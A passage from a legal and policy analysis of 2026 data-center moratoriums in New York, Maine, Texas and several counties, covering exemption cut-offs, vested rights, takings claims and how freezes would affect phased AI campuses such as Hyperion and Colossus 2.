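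New York's order does not affect local zoning or building permits. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), a project that needs no discretionary state permit can go ahead even if it has barely started. The order also exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or specified research.

The cut-off applies to each application separately, so a project can be partly exempt and partly frozen. A developer with a complete application for a wetlands permit but an incomplete one for an air permit could get permission to fill the wetland but not to install the generators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) advises developers to check whether later changes to a project could require another environmental review, which might bring an exempt project under the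 freeze. Kosek and Lee note that the order does not mention renewing permits for projects already under construction. They read it as not affecting renewals, but warn that the agency may interpret it more broadly.

Lawyers also differ on how long the pause can last. Davis Wright Tremaine finds no deadline for the environmental study that would end it. Kosek and Lee report that the study is due within 12 months, but that the pause has no fixed end date and lasts until the study is done.

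The state legislature had passed its own one-year pause in June. The bill's threshold is 20 MW, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), so it would cover many mid-sized projects that the governor's order leaves out. Hochul had still not signed it when supporters rallied for it on December 2, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

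### Maine: the exemption for Jay

Maine's bill, LD 307, was stricter. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, which matches descriptions of the bill that passed, would have barred state and local bodies from accepting applications or issuing approvals for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 1, 2027. It would not have canceled permits that developers already held, but it had no exemption for projects that still needed a permit. It also covered approvals for "operation", so officials might have had to deny a finished data center the last certificate it needed to operate.

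Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April over a $550 million project at a former paper mill in Jay. In her veto letter, Mills (2026) supported a pause in principle but objected to including a project that the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce all wanted. She wrote that she "would have signed this bill" if it had exempted the project. The legislature failed to override the veto.

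Like the Jay project, a data center planned at Loring, a former air force base, was at risk. The County's *Maine’s proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring* reports that the developer had an agreement with the utility for 24 MW, on top of 2 MW already available in the building. The total of 26 MW would have exceeded the 20 MW limit, even though the building existed and the power was secured. The developer might have had to stay below the limit until the freeze ended.

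Lawmakers had tried to add an exemption process aimed at projects in Jay and Sanford, according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, which did not become the final bill, shows how such a process could work. A developer would have applied to the Public Utilities Commission, the state's energy regulator, and shown that before the law took effect it had:

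- control of the site, through ownership, a purchase agreement, a long-term lease or an option on either
- a binding grid agreement, or written confirmation from the utility that the site had enough power without upgrades charged to other customers

The developer also had to show that it could promptly sign a construction contract and commit substantial money, though it didn't have to have done either yet. The project could not materially raise electricity or gas costs for other customers or harm local water supplies, and the commission could still refuse even if all these conditions were met.

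This cut-off is unusual because it depends on whether a developer has land and power, not on permits or construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues use land and power as two of their three signs of a fairly safe project. An exempt data center would have needed further approval to exceed the power demand in its petition, and the commission could not have approved an increase that took the data center's grid demand above 100 MW.

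### Counties, cities and other states

An early draft of the moratorium in Oldham County, Kentucky, exempted anyone who had applied for a construction permit before the ordinance took effect. The final version did not, and a developer that had already applied to build a 100 MW data center gave up on the project, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. The pause in Spartanburg County, South Carolina, also covers every application that officials have not finalized, according to The Voice of Blythewood's *SC counties are enacting data center moratoriums* (2026).

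York County, South Carolina, instead left the cut-off to state law and, if there is a dispute, to the courts. WRHI's *York County Council Passes Second Reading of $1.5 Billion Biopharma Deal* (2026) reports a 7–0 vote for a nine-month halt to special exceptions and other approvals in the county's unincorporated areas. The county said the halt would spare projects with vested rights, meaning a legal right to finish under the rules in force when officials approved the project or work began. WSOC-TV's *How a nine-month data center moratorium in SC impacts projects under construction* (2026) reports that neighbors of a campus that the developer QTS is building asked whether the halt would apply there. QTS plans nine buildings and had started only a few, so the answer could differ from one building to the next.

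A draft ordinance from the City of Savannah, Georgia, also has a vested-rights clause. The ordinance would cover data centers of 10 MW or more and bar owners from converting large warehouses into data centers, the approach SpaceXAI took with Colossus 2. Charlotte, North Carolina, uses a fixed date. According to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions*, developers can finish and operate any project the city approved before June 8, 2026.

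Several state bills would draw the line at permits. Maryland's would exempt operating data centers and projects that already have all their permits, according to *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* (Urwin, 2026). South Carolina's *Bill 5286* (South Carolina General Assembly, 2026) would bar "final approval" of permits and incentives until 2028, so officials could still review an application but not grant it. Georgia's bill would have excluded contracts finalized before July 1, 2026. Urwin mentions this right after a ban on nondisclosure agreements, so the exclusion may have applied to those agreements rather than to data centers with construction contracts.

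Vermont's S.205 would freeze construction of AI data centers above 100 MW until July 2030. It was still in committee in May, according to McGuireWoods' *Maine’s Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* (2026). A construction freeze that includes site preparation can be stricter than a permit freeze, because developers cannot clear and level the land while waiting for the freeze to end.

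Texas draws the line at grid connection. Governor Greg Abbott's August 3 order halted new data-center connections until regulators finish an audit, so a developer could have a building well under way and still be unable to switch it on.

The table lists cut-off events from strictest to loosest. The order is approximate because vested rights differ by state, and some developers secure power before permits and others after.

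| What a project needs to be exempt | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption; work stops at any stage | Federal bill (S. 4214, H.R. 9442) | Pending |
| An existing grid connection or approval for one | Texas order | In force since August 2026 |
| Every permit it needs | Maryland HB 120 | Had not advanced by May 2026 |
| Every permit it needs, including any to operate | Maine LD 307 | Vetoed in April 2026 |
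| Final approval of its application | South Carolina H. 5286 | In committee in May 2026 |
| Final approval of its application | Spartanburg County, South Carolina | County pause, 2026 |
| An approved application | Oldham County, Kentucky | Extended indefinitely in November 2025 |
| City approval before June 8, 2026 | Charlotte, North Carolina | In force |
| A vested right | York County, South Carolina | Passed second reading in mid-2026 |
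| A vested right | Savannah, Georgia | Draft |
| A complete state application by July 14, 2026 | New York order | In force |
| A submitted application | Oldham County's earlier draft | Exemption deleted |
| Land and power, plus a regulator's consent | Maine LD 307, Amendment B | Not adopted |

### The Clean Air Act's tests for when construction starts

None of these measures clearly uses the start of construction as its cut-off, though it is an obvious candidate. Lawmakers who wanted to use it could borrow one of two definitions from the federal Clean Air Act. The Act defines the start of construction because developers must get a permit before they build large new sources of pollution, such as gas turbines and diesel generators.

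The word "commence" serves partly to decide which projects started early enough to avoid newer rules, so it is already a grandfathering test. Under the definition that Congress wrote in 1977, a developer has commenced construction once it holds all the air permits it needs and has done one of the following:

- begun a continuous program of physical construction on the site
- signed binding construction contracts that it cannot cancel or change without substantial loss

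A project can therefore commence while its site is still an empty field. If a freeze used this test, it would exempt most of the capacity under construction and some of the 40–49 GW that is permitted but not begun, though nobody has published how much of the latter has binding construction contracts. The test could also deny an exemption to buildings already standing. Abilene's first shell was up when Crusoe applied for its turbine permit, so the site might have failed the test that day.

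"Begin actual construction" instead marks the work that a developer may not do until it has a permit. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulations define it as permanent physical work on the site, such as installing foundations and building supports or laying underground pipes. Signing contracts does not count, and under the agency's long-standing guidance neither does clearing or grading land. A freeze that exempted only projects past this point would therefore stop projects that had only cleared their sites, along with those at earlier stages.

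The EPA has been narrowing the term. The regulation refers to work on an "emissions unit", the equipment that pollutes, but for decades the EPA applied the term to the surrounding building too. In September 2025 the agency told Maricopa County, Arizona, that before getting a permit, a company could build parts of a plant that contain no polluting equipment. It also announced plans to rewrite the rule. In May 2026 the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke was still referring clients to an analysis of how the EPA "may" redefine the term.

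The narrower meaning would let data-center developers build the halls that hold the computers and wait for a permit only before installing turbines and generators. But it would hurt them if a freeze exempted projects that had "begun actual construction". Even a finished data hall would not count, because it does not pollute, and the developer would need to have started work on the generators. To exempt projects based on their data halls, a freeze that used the phrase would have to specify that work on the hall qualifies.

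Air permits also expire. A developer generally loses a major federal air permit if construction does not start within 18 months, or stops for 18 months, unless the permitting agency grants an extension. If a long freeze stops a project, the developer could therefore lose the permit and have to apply again.

### The tax-credit tests

Tax law has dealt with the same problem for wind and solar farms, whose owners can often claim a credit only if construction began before a deadline. Developers could show that construction had begun in time in two ways under guidance that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) first issued in 2013.

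The physical work test requires "physical work of a significant nature". The IRS looks at the kind of work and sets no minimum amount. Digging holes for foundations counts, but clearing land, leveling it, test drilling, getting permits and arranging financing do not. Factory work on a custom part, such as a large transformer, can also count if it is done under a binding contract, but not if the manufacturer normally keeps that part in stock.

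A developer passes the 5% test once it has paid or incurred at least 5% of the project's total cost, excluding land, whether or not construction has begun. A deposit on equipment generally does not count until the seller has delivered the equipment or is about to.

Under either test, the developer must then make continuous progress. The IRS assumes the developer has done so if the project is in service by the end of the fourth calendar year after the year construction began. If a freeze used the same rule, the developer of a data center begun in December 2026 could put it in service as late as the end of 2030 without having to prove continuous progress.

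The 5% test is easy to exploit. Wind and solar developers bought equipment early and stored it to qualify projects they had barely started. In July 2025 Congress required wind and solar projects that begin construction after July 4, 2026 to be in service by the end of 2027 to get the credit. President Trump told the Treasury to stop developers from artificially speeding up their eligibility, and in August 2025 the IRS withdrew the 5% test for all wind and solar projects except small solar ones.

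Data centers would qualify even more easily under the 5% test, because servers and networking equipment are portable and make up about two-thirds of their cost. A company could reach 5% by taking delivery of about 7% of the servers and storing them in a warehouse. A freeze that used this test could exempt projects with no physical work on site, and would favor the companies with the most cash. The physical work test would exempt roughly the sites that have foundations, plus any with custom equipment already in production.

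### One project tested against every line

Suppose a freeze begins when a developer is planning a data center with 300 MW of facility power, enough for about 110,000 chips of the kind used at Abilene. The developer has every permit it needs to build, and a technology company has signed a lease for the finished building. Crews have cleared the land but not started the foundations.

For the 5% test, the developer's costs would be:

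- 300 MW ÷ 1.3 ≈ 230 MW of IT power
- 0.23 GW × $38 billion per gigawatt (Epoch AI's estimate) ≈ $8.8 billion in total
- 5% of $8.8 billion ≈ $440 million

If the test left out servers and counted only buildings, land and utility works, the threshold would be about $140 million. Clearing land costs far less than either threshold, so the developer would pass the test only if it had already bought a lot of equipment.

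| Line | Could the project continue? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal bill | No | It stops construction at every stage |
| Texas order | Depends | Permits and a lease do not guarantee a grid connection |
| Maryland bill | Yes | The developer has all its permits |
| Maine LD 307 | Yes, at first | Officials could not issue any further approval until November 2027 |
| South Carolina bill, Spartanburg and Oldham counties | Yes | No application is still pending |
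| Charlotte | Yes | The city approved it before the cut-off date |
| York County and Savannah | Probably | State law decides whether its rights have vested |
| New York order | Yes | It has no incomplete state application |
| Oldham County's earlier draft | Yes | The developer applied before the freeze |
| Maine Amendment B | Yes, if its permits are final | The amendment also blocks permits that have not taken final effect |
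| Clean Air Act, "commence" | Depends | It needs a binding construction contract |
| Clean Air Act, "begin actual construction" | No | It has no foundations |
| Tax credits, physical work | No, unless a factory is making custom equipment for it | Clearing land does not count |
| Tax credits, 5% of cost | Probably not | It would need about $440 million in qualifying costs |

The lease could matter under "commence" if it binds the developer to deliver a building and would be very expensive to break, though a contract with a builder would be stronger evidence. None of the other lines depends on whether a project has a tenant.

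The results would change if the developer lacked just the air permit for its backup generators. It would fail the Maryland test, and under Maine's bill it could not get the permit until late 2027. In New York, it could continue only if the state had already judged the air permit application complete. It would also not meet the definition of "commence", no matter how many contracts it had signed.

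Pouring foundations would let the project pass the physical work test and the older version of "begin actual construction", but it would still have to stop under the federal bill. Foundations are a small part of an $8.8 billion project, so a developer who expected a freeze based on either test would have good reason to pour some before it took effect.

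## Which unfinished projects would the law protect?

A developer whose project misses a freeze's cut-off may still have a legal right to finish it. The developer would usually claim a vested right against a city or county, which can arise as early as the first filing or as late as the start of building work, depending on the state. Protection against Congress would be much weaker, because state vesting rules do not bind it and the Constitution would more likely entitle the developer to money than to permission to build.

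### When the right to build vests

Officials can generally apply new land-use rules to any project that has not been built, unless the developer has a vested right to build under the old rules. States grant vested rights at different stages of a project. Granting them earlier gives developers more certainty but leaves officials less room to respond to a use they did not foresee.

In Washington State, rights vest when a developer files a complete building-permit application that meets the rules in force that day. Courts do not consider how much the developer has spent, but the type of application matters. In *Potala Village Kirkland v. City of Kirkland* (2014), a developer had filed a complete application for a shoreline permit, but none for a building permit, when the city imposed a moratorium. A state appeals court held that the developer had no vested right to the old zoning. This rule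 would apply in Seattle, which recently passed a data-center moratorium, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

Texas protects developers even earlier. Under chapter 245 of its Local Government Code, the first permit application fixes the rules for that permit and every later permit the project needs. The application does not have to be complete, and filing a development plan or a plat (a map dividing the land into lots) has the same effect. The chapter has exceptions for some zoning changes and for rules that prevent imminent harm. It binds cities, counties and other local bodies but not state agencies, so it would not help a developer against Governor Abbott's halt to grid connections.

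Virginia, which has the country's largest cluster of data centers, requires three things:

- a "significant affirmative governmental act" that allows a specific project, such as an approved site plan or a rezoning for a particular use
- good-faith reliance on that act
- substantial expenses or extensive obligations that the developer took on because of it

California is the strictest of the four. A developer there normally needs a building permit and must have done substantial work in good-faith reliance on it. The leading case is *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976). Avco was preparing a coastal tract in Orange County for housing. It had an approved subdivision map and a grading permit, and was putting in streets, storm drains and utilities. It had spent or owed about $2.8 million by February 1973, when a new law began to require a separate coastal permit.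 The California Supreme Court held that Avco had no vested right, despite this spending, because it did not yet have building permits.

California later gave developers two ways to secure their rights earlier. One is a development agreement, a contract in which a city or county promises not to change its rules for a project. The other is a special subdivision map that locks in the rules when officials approve it. A data-center developer with neither, like Avco, has no protected right to build until it has a building permit and has done substantial work.

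### The same project in four states

The 300 MW project in the previous section already had all its permits. The table shows whether the developer could claim a vested right if a local freeze with no exemptions arrived earlier in the project's life, at each of four successive stages.

| Stage when the freeze begins | Washington | Texas | Virginia | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First permit application filed, but incomplete | No | Yes | No | No |
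| Complete building-permit application filed, nothing approved | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Site plan approved and $20 million spent in reliance on it, building permit pending | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Building permit issued and foundations in place | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At the third stage, a developer in California would be as exposed as one that had spent nothing, while a developer in Texas would have had protection since its first filing. By the fourth stage, the differences between states have disappeared. Most of the 57–66 GW under construction should therefore be safe from a local freeze, at least for buildings that have permits and visible work. State law matters most for the 40–49 GW that is permitted but not begun, and for projects still waiting for approval.

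A vested right normally covers only the project that officials approved. It does not guarantee the developer electricity or water, or replace a missing air permit.

### Chatham County, North Carolina

North Carolina's rules combine elements of all these approaches. Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026), filed on April 23, quotes parts of the state law on local moratoriums, which exempts several kinds of project unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety. The exemptions include projects with a valid building permit and development on which the owner has already made "substantial expenditures" in good-faith reliance on an earlier valid approval. A developer that has filed a complete application but whose project isn't exempt can choose the old rules, though the moratorium law appears to make it wait until officials resume processing permits. Eco TIP West argues that a separate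 "permit choice" law lets it proceed immediately.

The company owns an industrial site of more than 400 acres, where it plans a data center of about 750 MW that would include cryptocurrency mining. Between 2022 and 2023 it obtained permits to demolish an old plant, grade land and extend water and sewer lines. Its invoices total $11,313,768. In October 2025 Duke Energy, the local utility, wanted proof that the zoning allowed a data center. The company's lawyer told the county that without a letter by 5:30 that afternoon, the project would lose its place in the queue for power. The county issued a zoning interpretation the same day and confirmed the next day that the site could have a data center "by right", meaning without a special permit.

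Chatham County's commissioners unanimously adopted a 12-month moratorium on February 11, 2026. The county's *Data Center Moratorium* explains that officials wanted time to study water and energy demand, noise and pollution before allowing any projects. Eco TIP West had filed a site plan at 3:09 p.m. that day, a few hours before the vote. The county stopped processing the plan and in March refused to exempt the project, so the company sued.

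Eco TIP West argued that the moratorium was invalid for everyone because the county had not explained which alternatives it considered, and because the main clause appeared to pause new zoning rules instead of approvals. It also argued that its own project was exempt even if the moratorium was valid, because the October zoning letter counted as a development permit and the company had spent $11.3 million relying on that letter and earlier approvals.

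The company's case was weak on reliance because most of the permits it lists came more than two years before the zoning letter, and demolition, grading and sewer lines would be useful to almost any industrial buyer. The lawyer even wrote in an October email that the company's "purchaser" needed the letter. But state law defines development to include demolition and grading, and does not clearly require each early permit to mention the final use.

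The company won when a state judge rejected the moratorium, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. A trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, but it shows how little a developer may need to spend to be protected. The head of the county's economic development agency had told commissioners that a new data center would bring a $2 billion investment. Eco TIP West's $11.3 million is about 0.6% of that, and the company had not started constructing a data-center building.

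### Imperial County, California

The dispute in Imperial County is over a complex of nearly a million square feet that could use about 750,000 gallons of water a day and more power than the entire county used in 2024, according to KPBS's *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium* (2026). In June 2026 the county's supervisors froze all data-center approvals for 45 days, and in July they extended the freeze to 365 days. inewsource (2026) reported that staff could keep processing applications but not approve them, and that the county's lawyer said pending projects would have to meet any new rules that came out of the process.

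The developer, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, could win its suit without proving a vested right. California lets a county adopt an emergency freeze only if it finds that residents' health, safety or welfare faces a "current and immediate threat" and that approving projects would cause it. Judge Jeffrey Jones concluded in Imperial County Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2026), dated August 21, that the county had not made these findings. In the first ordinance, the county found only that approvals "may result" in development that conflicted with future rules. In the July extension, it changed this to "would result" and noted that approvals were imminent, but still identified no harm beyond general "concerns regarding adverse effects".

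Jones ordered the county to set both ordinances aside. But he declined to decide how a freeze would affect applications the county had already accepted as complete, or which zoning rules governed the project. He also refused to order the county to process the project's applications in a particular way. He wrote that if the county had stated facts showing a threat, the court would not have reweighed them, so the county could try again with a freeze that states such facts. The county announced on August 31 that it would propose a new moratorium designed to address the ruling (Imperial County, 2026). It was still working on one on September 22, according to *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026).

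The developer lost a separate case about its approvals. The county had treated the project's permits as "ministerial", meaning that staff only check applications against fixed rules, without environmental review. A second judge, L. Brooks Anderholt, rejected this, so the project now needs a full environmental study (Dodd, 2026, *Judge rules data center project must undergo full environmental review*). Anderholt found that the county had illegally shielded the complex from state review, according to Suzuki (2026), in *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*. Under *Avco*, the project probably has no vested right in the meantime, so a better-drafted freeze could stop it.

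### Other suits in 2026

Some local governments have repealed a freeze or made an exception to it before a court ruled on the merits. Hill County, Texas, rescinded its moratorium two weeks after adopting it, when a developer sued for $100 million, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The developer argued that the county could not impose a freeze on anyone because Texas counties generally have no zoning power. WilmerHale reports that the developer dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees. In Lowell, Massachusetts, the data-center company Markley sued over a 360-day ban and reached an agreement that let it continue with expansion plans made before the ban, GBH (2026) reports. A court later paused the expansion in a separate case over a state environmental decision.

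The threat of a lawsuit can also prevent a freeze. Forsyth County, North Carolina, voted down a moratorium after its attorney warned of legal challenges, according to *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns* (Laissle, 2026).

A developer that claims a county took its property without due process must first show that it had a property right, which usually depends on state vesting law. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a challenge to a data-center moratorium partly because the developer was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it had, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer can file again.

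### Why Congress has a freer hand

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. If Congress used its power over interstate commerce to stop data-center construction, a developer with a vested right under Texas or Washington law would still have to stop, because that right would protect it only from state and local officials.

The developer could not easily rely on the rule against retroactive laws either. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume a law does not attach new legal consequences to past events unless Congress clearly says otherwise. But the Court added that a law is not retroactive merely because it upsets plans people made under the old rules. A ban on further construction regulates future conduct, even if the developer has already poured the foundations. Even if the presumption did apply, clear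 text would overcome it. The federal bill's statement that construction may not "proceed" is probably clear enough, though developers would have a better argument against a vaguer bill.

Due process is also a weak defense against an economic law. Courts ask only whether Congress had a legitimate purpose and a rational way of pursuing it. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Supreme Court used this standard to uphold a law that made coal companies pay benefits to miners who had left the industry before the law passed. In a rare exception, *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Court blocked a law that required a company to fund health care for retired miners decades after it had left the coal business, but the five justices in the majority could not agree on why. A construction freeze would not charge companies for past conduct, so it is closer to ordinary regulation than either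 law was.

Contracts would not protect a project from a freeze by Congress either. WilmerHale expects developers to argue in future suits that freezes unconstitutionally impair their contracts, but the Constitution's Contracts Clause applies only to states. Congress can pass a law that makes a lease or building contract impossible to perform.

### When the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts also apply this to regulations, but only very restrictive ones. If a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of land, the owner is usually entitled to payment under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). A data-center freeze would rarely do that, since the owner could still use the land for something else, such as a warehouse or a factory.

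Most developers would instead have to rely on *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 stories above it, and the city refused in order to preserve a landmark. The Supreme Court found no taking, because the owner could still run the station and earn a reasonable return. Courts now weigh the three factors that the Court used:

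- how much the regulation costs the owner
- how far it interferes with "investment-backed expectations", meaning plans on which the owner reasonably spent money
- the character of the government's action, such as whether it physically occupies the property or adjusts burdens across the economy for a public purpose

The closest precedent on moratoriums is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A regional agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan. Landowners argued that the agency automatically owed them compensation because they had lost all use of their land during that time. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3. It reasoned that land keeps value during a temporary ban because the owner can expect to use it later, so courts should apply the *Penn Central* factors. But it suggested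 that moratoriums longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

*Tahoe-Sierra* helps the government, but the owner of a half-built data center would have a stronger case than the owners of the empty lots at Lake Tahoe did. The data center's owner has spent far more, probably with official approval, and an unfinished building loses value faster than bare land. The federal freeze also has no end date, so it is harder to describe as temporary. The government could reply that the freeze affects a whole industry and protects the public. It could also argue that anyone who began building after March 2026, when the sponsors announced the bill, knew the risk. But a bill that Congress has not passed is weak evidence of what a developer should have expected.

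### What compensation might come to

If a court did find a taking, it would normally pay the developer for the property's loss in market value, but not for money already spent or profits the developer had hoped to make. For a temporary taking, courts often base the award on the rent the property could have earned.

The 300 MW project gives a sense of scale. At Epoch AI's $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, its land, buildings and utility works would cost about $2.8 billion. Suppose the developer has spent half of that, $1.4 billion, the site is worth the same amount, and no servers have arrived. If tying up that money costs 8% a year:

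- a two-year freeze costs $1.4 billion × 8% × 2 ≈ $220 million, or 16% of the site's value
- a five-year freeze costs about $560 million, or 40%
- a permanent ban costs $1.1 billion, or 79%, if the owner can sell the site for other uses at $300 million

The developer would probably get nothing in the first case and could easily lose in the second. Even the third is uncertain, because the Supreme Court has cited older decisions that denied compensation to owners who lost roughly 75% and 90% of their property's value. The outcome would also depend on what the court compared the loss with. If it treated the half-built building as part of a large campus with several buildings already earning rent, the $1.1 billion loss would be a much smaller share of the campus's value.

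Servers, which account for about $6 billion of the project's planned cost, would complicate the claim because a developer can resell them or move them to another country. A national freeze could still lower their resale price if many owners tried to sell at once.

Nationwide, the land, buildings and utility works for 57 GW of facility power would cost about $530 billion. If the average site were half paid for, developers would have about $260 billion at stake. The government would owe about $42 billion if every owner recovered 16% of its spending, and about $210 billion if every owner recovered 79%. Most claims would probably fail, so the actual bill should be far lower, but Congress could not know its size when it voted.

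### Federal orders that stopped work already under way

Federal agencies have twice in recent years ordered companies to stop large projects they had already begun, and judges responded quickly both times.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In late May the Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, which halted work on 33 wells. Companies that served the rigs sued, and on June 22 federal judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*. He found that the department had not explained why one rig's failure justified stopping all the others. The department's report had also wrongly implied that outside experts endorsed the moratorium.

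The companies won in court within a month, but the ruling did not get the rigs back to work. On July 12 the department issued a second moratorium, with a longer explanation, that covered largely the same rigs. It ended on October 12, and new permits were slow to follow. The companies lost most of the drilling time they would have lost under the first order.

Offshore wind developers did better. In April 2025 the Interior Department stopped work on Empire Wind, off New York, then let it resume a month later after talks with the state. In August it stopped Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, which was about 80% complete and had 45 of its 65 turbines in place. Federal judge Royce Lamberth let construction resume a month later, finding that the developer would probably win its case and that the delay was causing it irreparable harm. In December the department suspended five wind farms under construction,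 including those two, citing classified national security information. By early February 2026, judges had let work resume on all five.

These developers had federal approvals and had spent billions of dollars, which helped them show that a delay would do serious harm. They won because the agency had probably broken the rules for how agencies make decisions, not because they had proved a constitutional right to finish.

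### Why a statute is harder to overturn

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored important evidence or did not give a reasonable explanation. In court, the agency generally has to rely on the reasons it gave when it made the decision. It must also follow required procedures and explain why it is changing its position, especially when companies have relied on its earlier approvals.

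When Congress passes a law, it does not have to compile evidence, respond to objections or explain why the law covers half-finished buildings. The reasoning that defeated the first drilling moratorium would therefore be little help against the Sanders bill, though developers could still challenge how an agency enforced it. Similarly, New York's governor needs legal authority to issue an order, so developers have more grounds to challenge Hochul's pause than they would have to challenge the legislature's bill if she signed it.

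The remedy also depends on whether the freeze comes from an agency order or a statute. A developer that defeats an agency order can often return to work within weeks. A developer that wins a takings claim against a statute gets money, usually after years in the US Court of Federal Claims, but the freeze stays in force.

Developers with federal contracts may have a stronger claim than other owners. In *Mobil Oil Exploration v. United States* (2000), two oil companies had paid the government $156 million for leases off North Carolina. In 1990 Congress passed a law that delayed approval of their plans to explore for oil. The Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and had to return the money. The companies got their refund ten years after the law passed, but the ruling did not give them permission to drill. A data center on land leased from a federal agency might make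 a similar claim, depending on the lease.

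## How would a freeze treat campuses built in phases?

Large AI campuses are the hardest case for a freeze because one site can have running, half-built and untouched buildings at the same time. Developers often secure the land, zoning and grid connection once for the whole site, then obtain building permits, air permits, loans and chips for a few buildings at a time. A freeze that exempts existing projects must therefore specify whether the exemption covers the whole campus or only the parts that have reached the cut-off.

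Crusoe filed an air-permit application for only the first two buildings at Abilene. An existing 200 MW substation could power those two, but the other six needed a larger one that was still unfinished when the first building opened, according to Epoch AI. Chips also arrive in batches. A company filing for Colossus 2 describes a first cluster of 110,000 chips, a second of the same size, and then at least 220,000 more.

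OpenAI's Shackelford County campus, known as Stargate Frontier, was well under construction when Texas approved its full power plant on November 19, 2026. The new permit allows 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 MW, according to Thomas (2026) in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW...*. The earlier permit allowed only 210 engines with 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. If Texas had frozen air permits a week earlier, the developer could have kept building but would have had power for fewer than half of its computers.

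Loans and permits don't always cover the same parts of a campus. Hyperion's initial financing was $27 billion, according to The Next Web, and Meta has since raised its planned investment to more than $50 billion, so the later phases will need more money. At Prometheus, Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio, banks are selling about $3 billion of construction loans in a single deal that covers the buildings and their power plants, according to Hoodline (2026), which cites Bloomberg. A freeze that stopped the power plants but not the buildings could leave those lenders with buildings that cannot operate.

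### Where six campuses stand

The table shows IT power in megawatts, based on Epoch AI's latest estimates as of late November 2026. Epoch AI says about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Nobody publishes a full list of the permits each campus still lacks, so the last column gives the main approvals known or likely to be outstanding.

| Campus | Running | Building started, not running | Projected total | Approvals still needed |
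|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 824 | None of the original eight buildings | 824 | Permits for any expansion |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | 0 | 2,064 | 2,064 by the end of 2029 | State approval of seven more gas plants for Meta's larger plan |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 346 | 1,022 by mid-2028 | Any outstanding permits for the third gas plant |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 | 368 | 2,263 by mid-2028 | Any outstanding village approvals for a redesign |
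| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | Two shells of unknown capacity | 636 without those shells | Any outstanding permits for the two shells |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | About 285 | 1,531 by February 2027 | Air permits for any further turbines |

Abilene's total is less certain than it looks. Oracle confirmed on September 10 that six of the eight buildings were ready. Epoch AI assumes the last two opened around November 1, based on how long an earlier building took. Plans have also changed since construction began. Epoch AI reported in April that OpenAI had pulled out of an expansion there, and the *OpenAI* entry in Baxtel's data-center directory lists an expansion in progress with some phases canceled.

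At Hyperion, three buildings were complete in September and their cooling was nearly finished. Five more were at various stages, and the ninth was only an outline on the ground. None is running yet. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that all nine will be operational by the end of 2028, when the utility, Entergy, plans to have two gas plants ready next to the campus. A third plant, due in 2029, would raise the campus's power from 1,117 MW to 2,064 MW. If a freeze today exempted only energized buildings, it would exempt none at Hyperion, not even the three complete ones.

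In July, Meta announced an expansion well beyond those nine buildings, to 5 GW (WRNO, *Meta Confirms Expansion Of Richland Parish Data Center*, 2026). The expansion depends on seven more gas plants, plus batteries and hundreds of miles of transmission lines. In late September, two regulatory hearings remained (Mckendry, *Two hearings stand between Meta and its power buildout*, 2026). In mid-November, Entergy was still preparing to ask for approval of the seven plants (Hawkins, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar*, 2026).

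Prometheus has 27 buildings spread along a business park, including weatherproof tents, conventional buildings, and others provided by the developers QTS and Vantage. The table lists 676 MW on the assumption that two gas plants were fully running by November 30, as project documents had suggested. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* reported evidence for only 471 MW in August. Six tents that looked finished in August may not have power until a third plant is ready in mid-2028.

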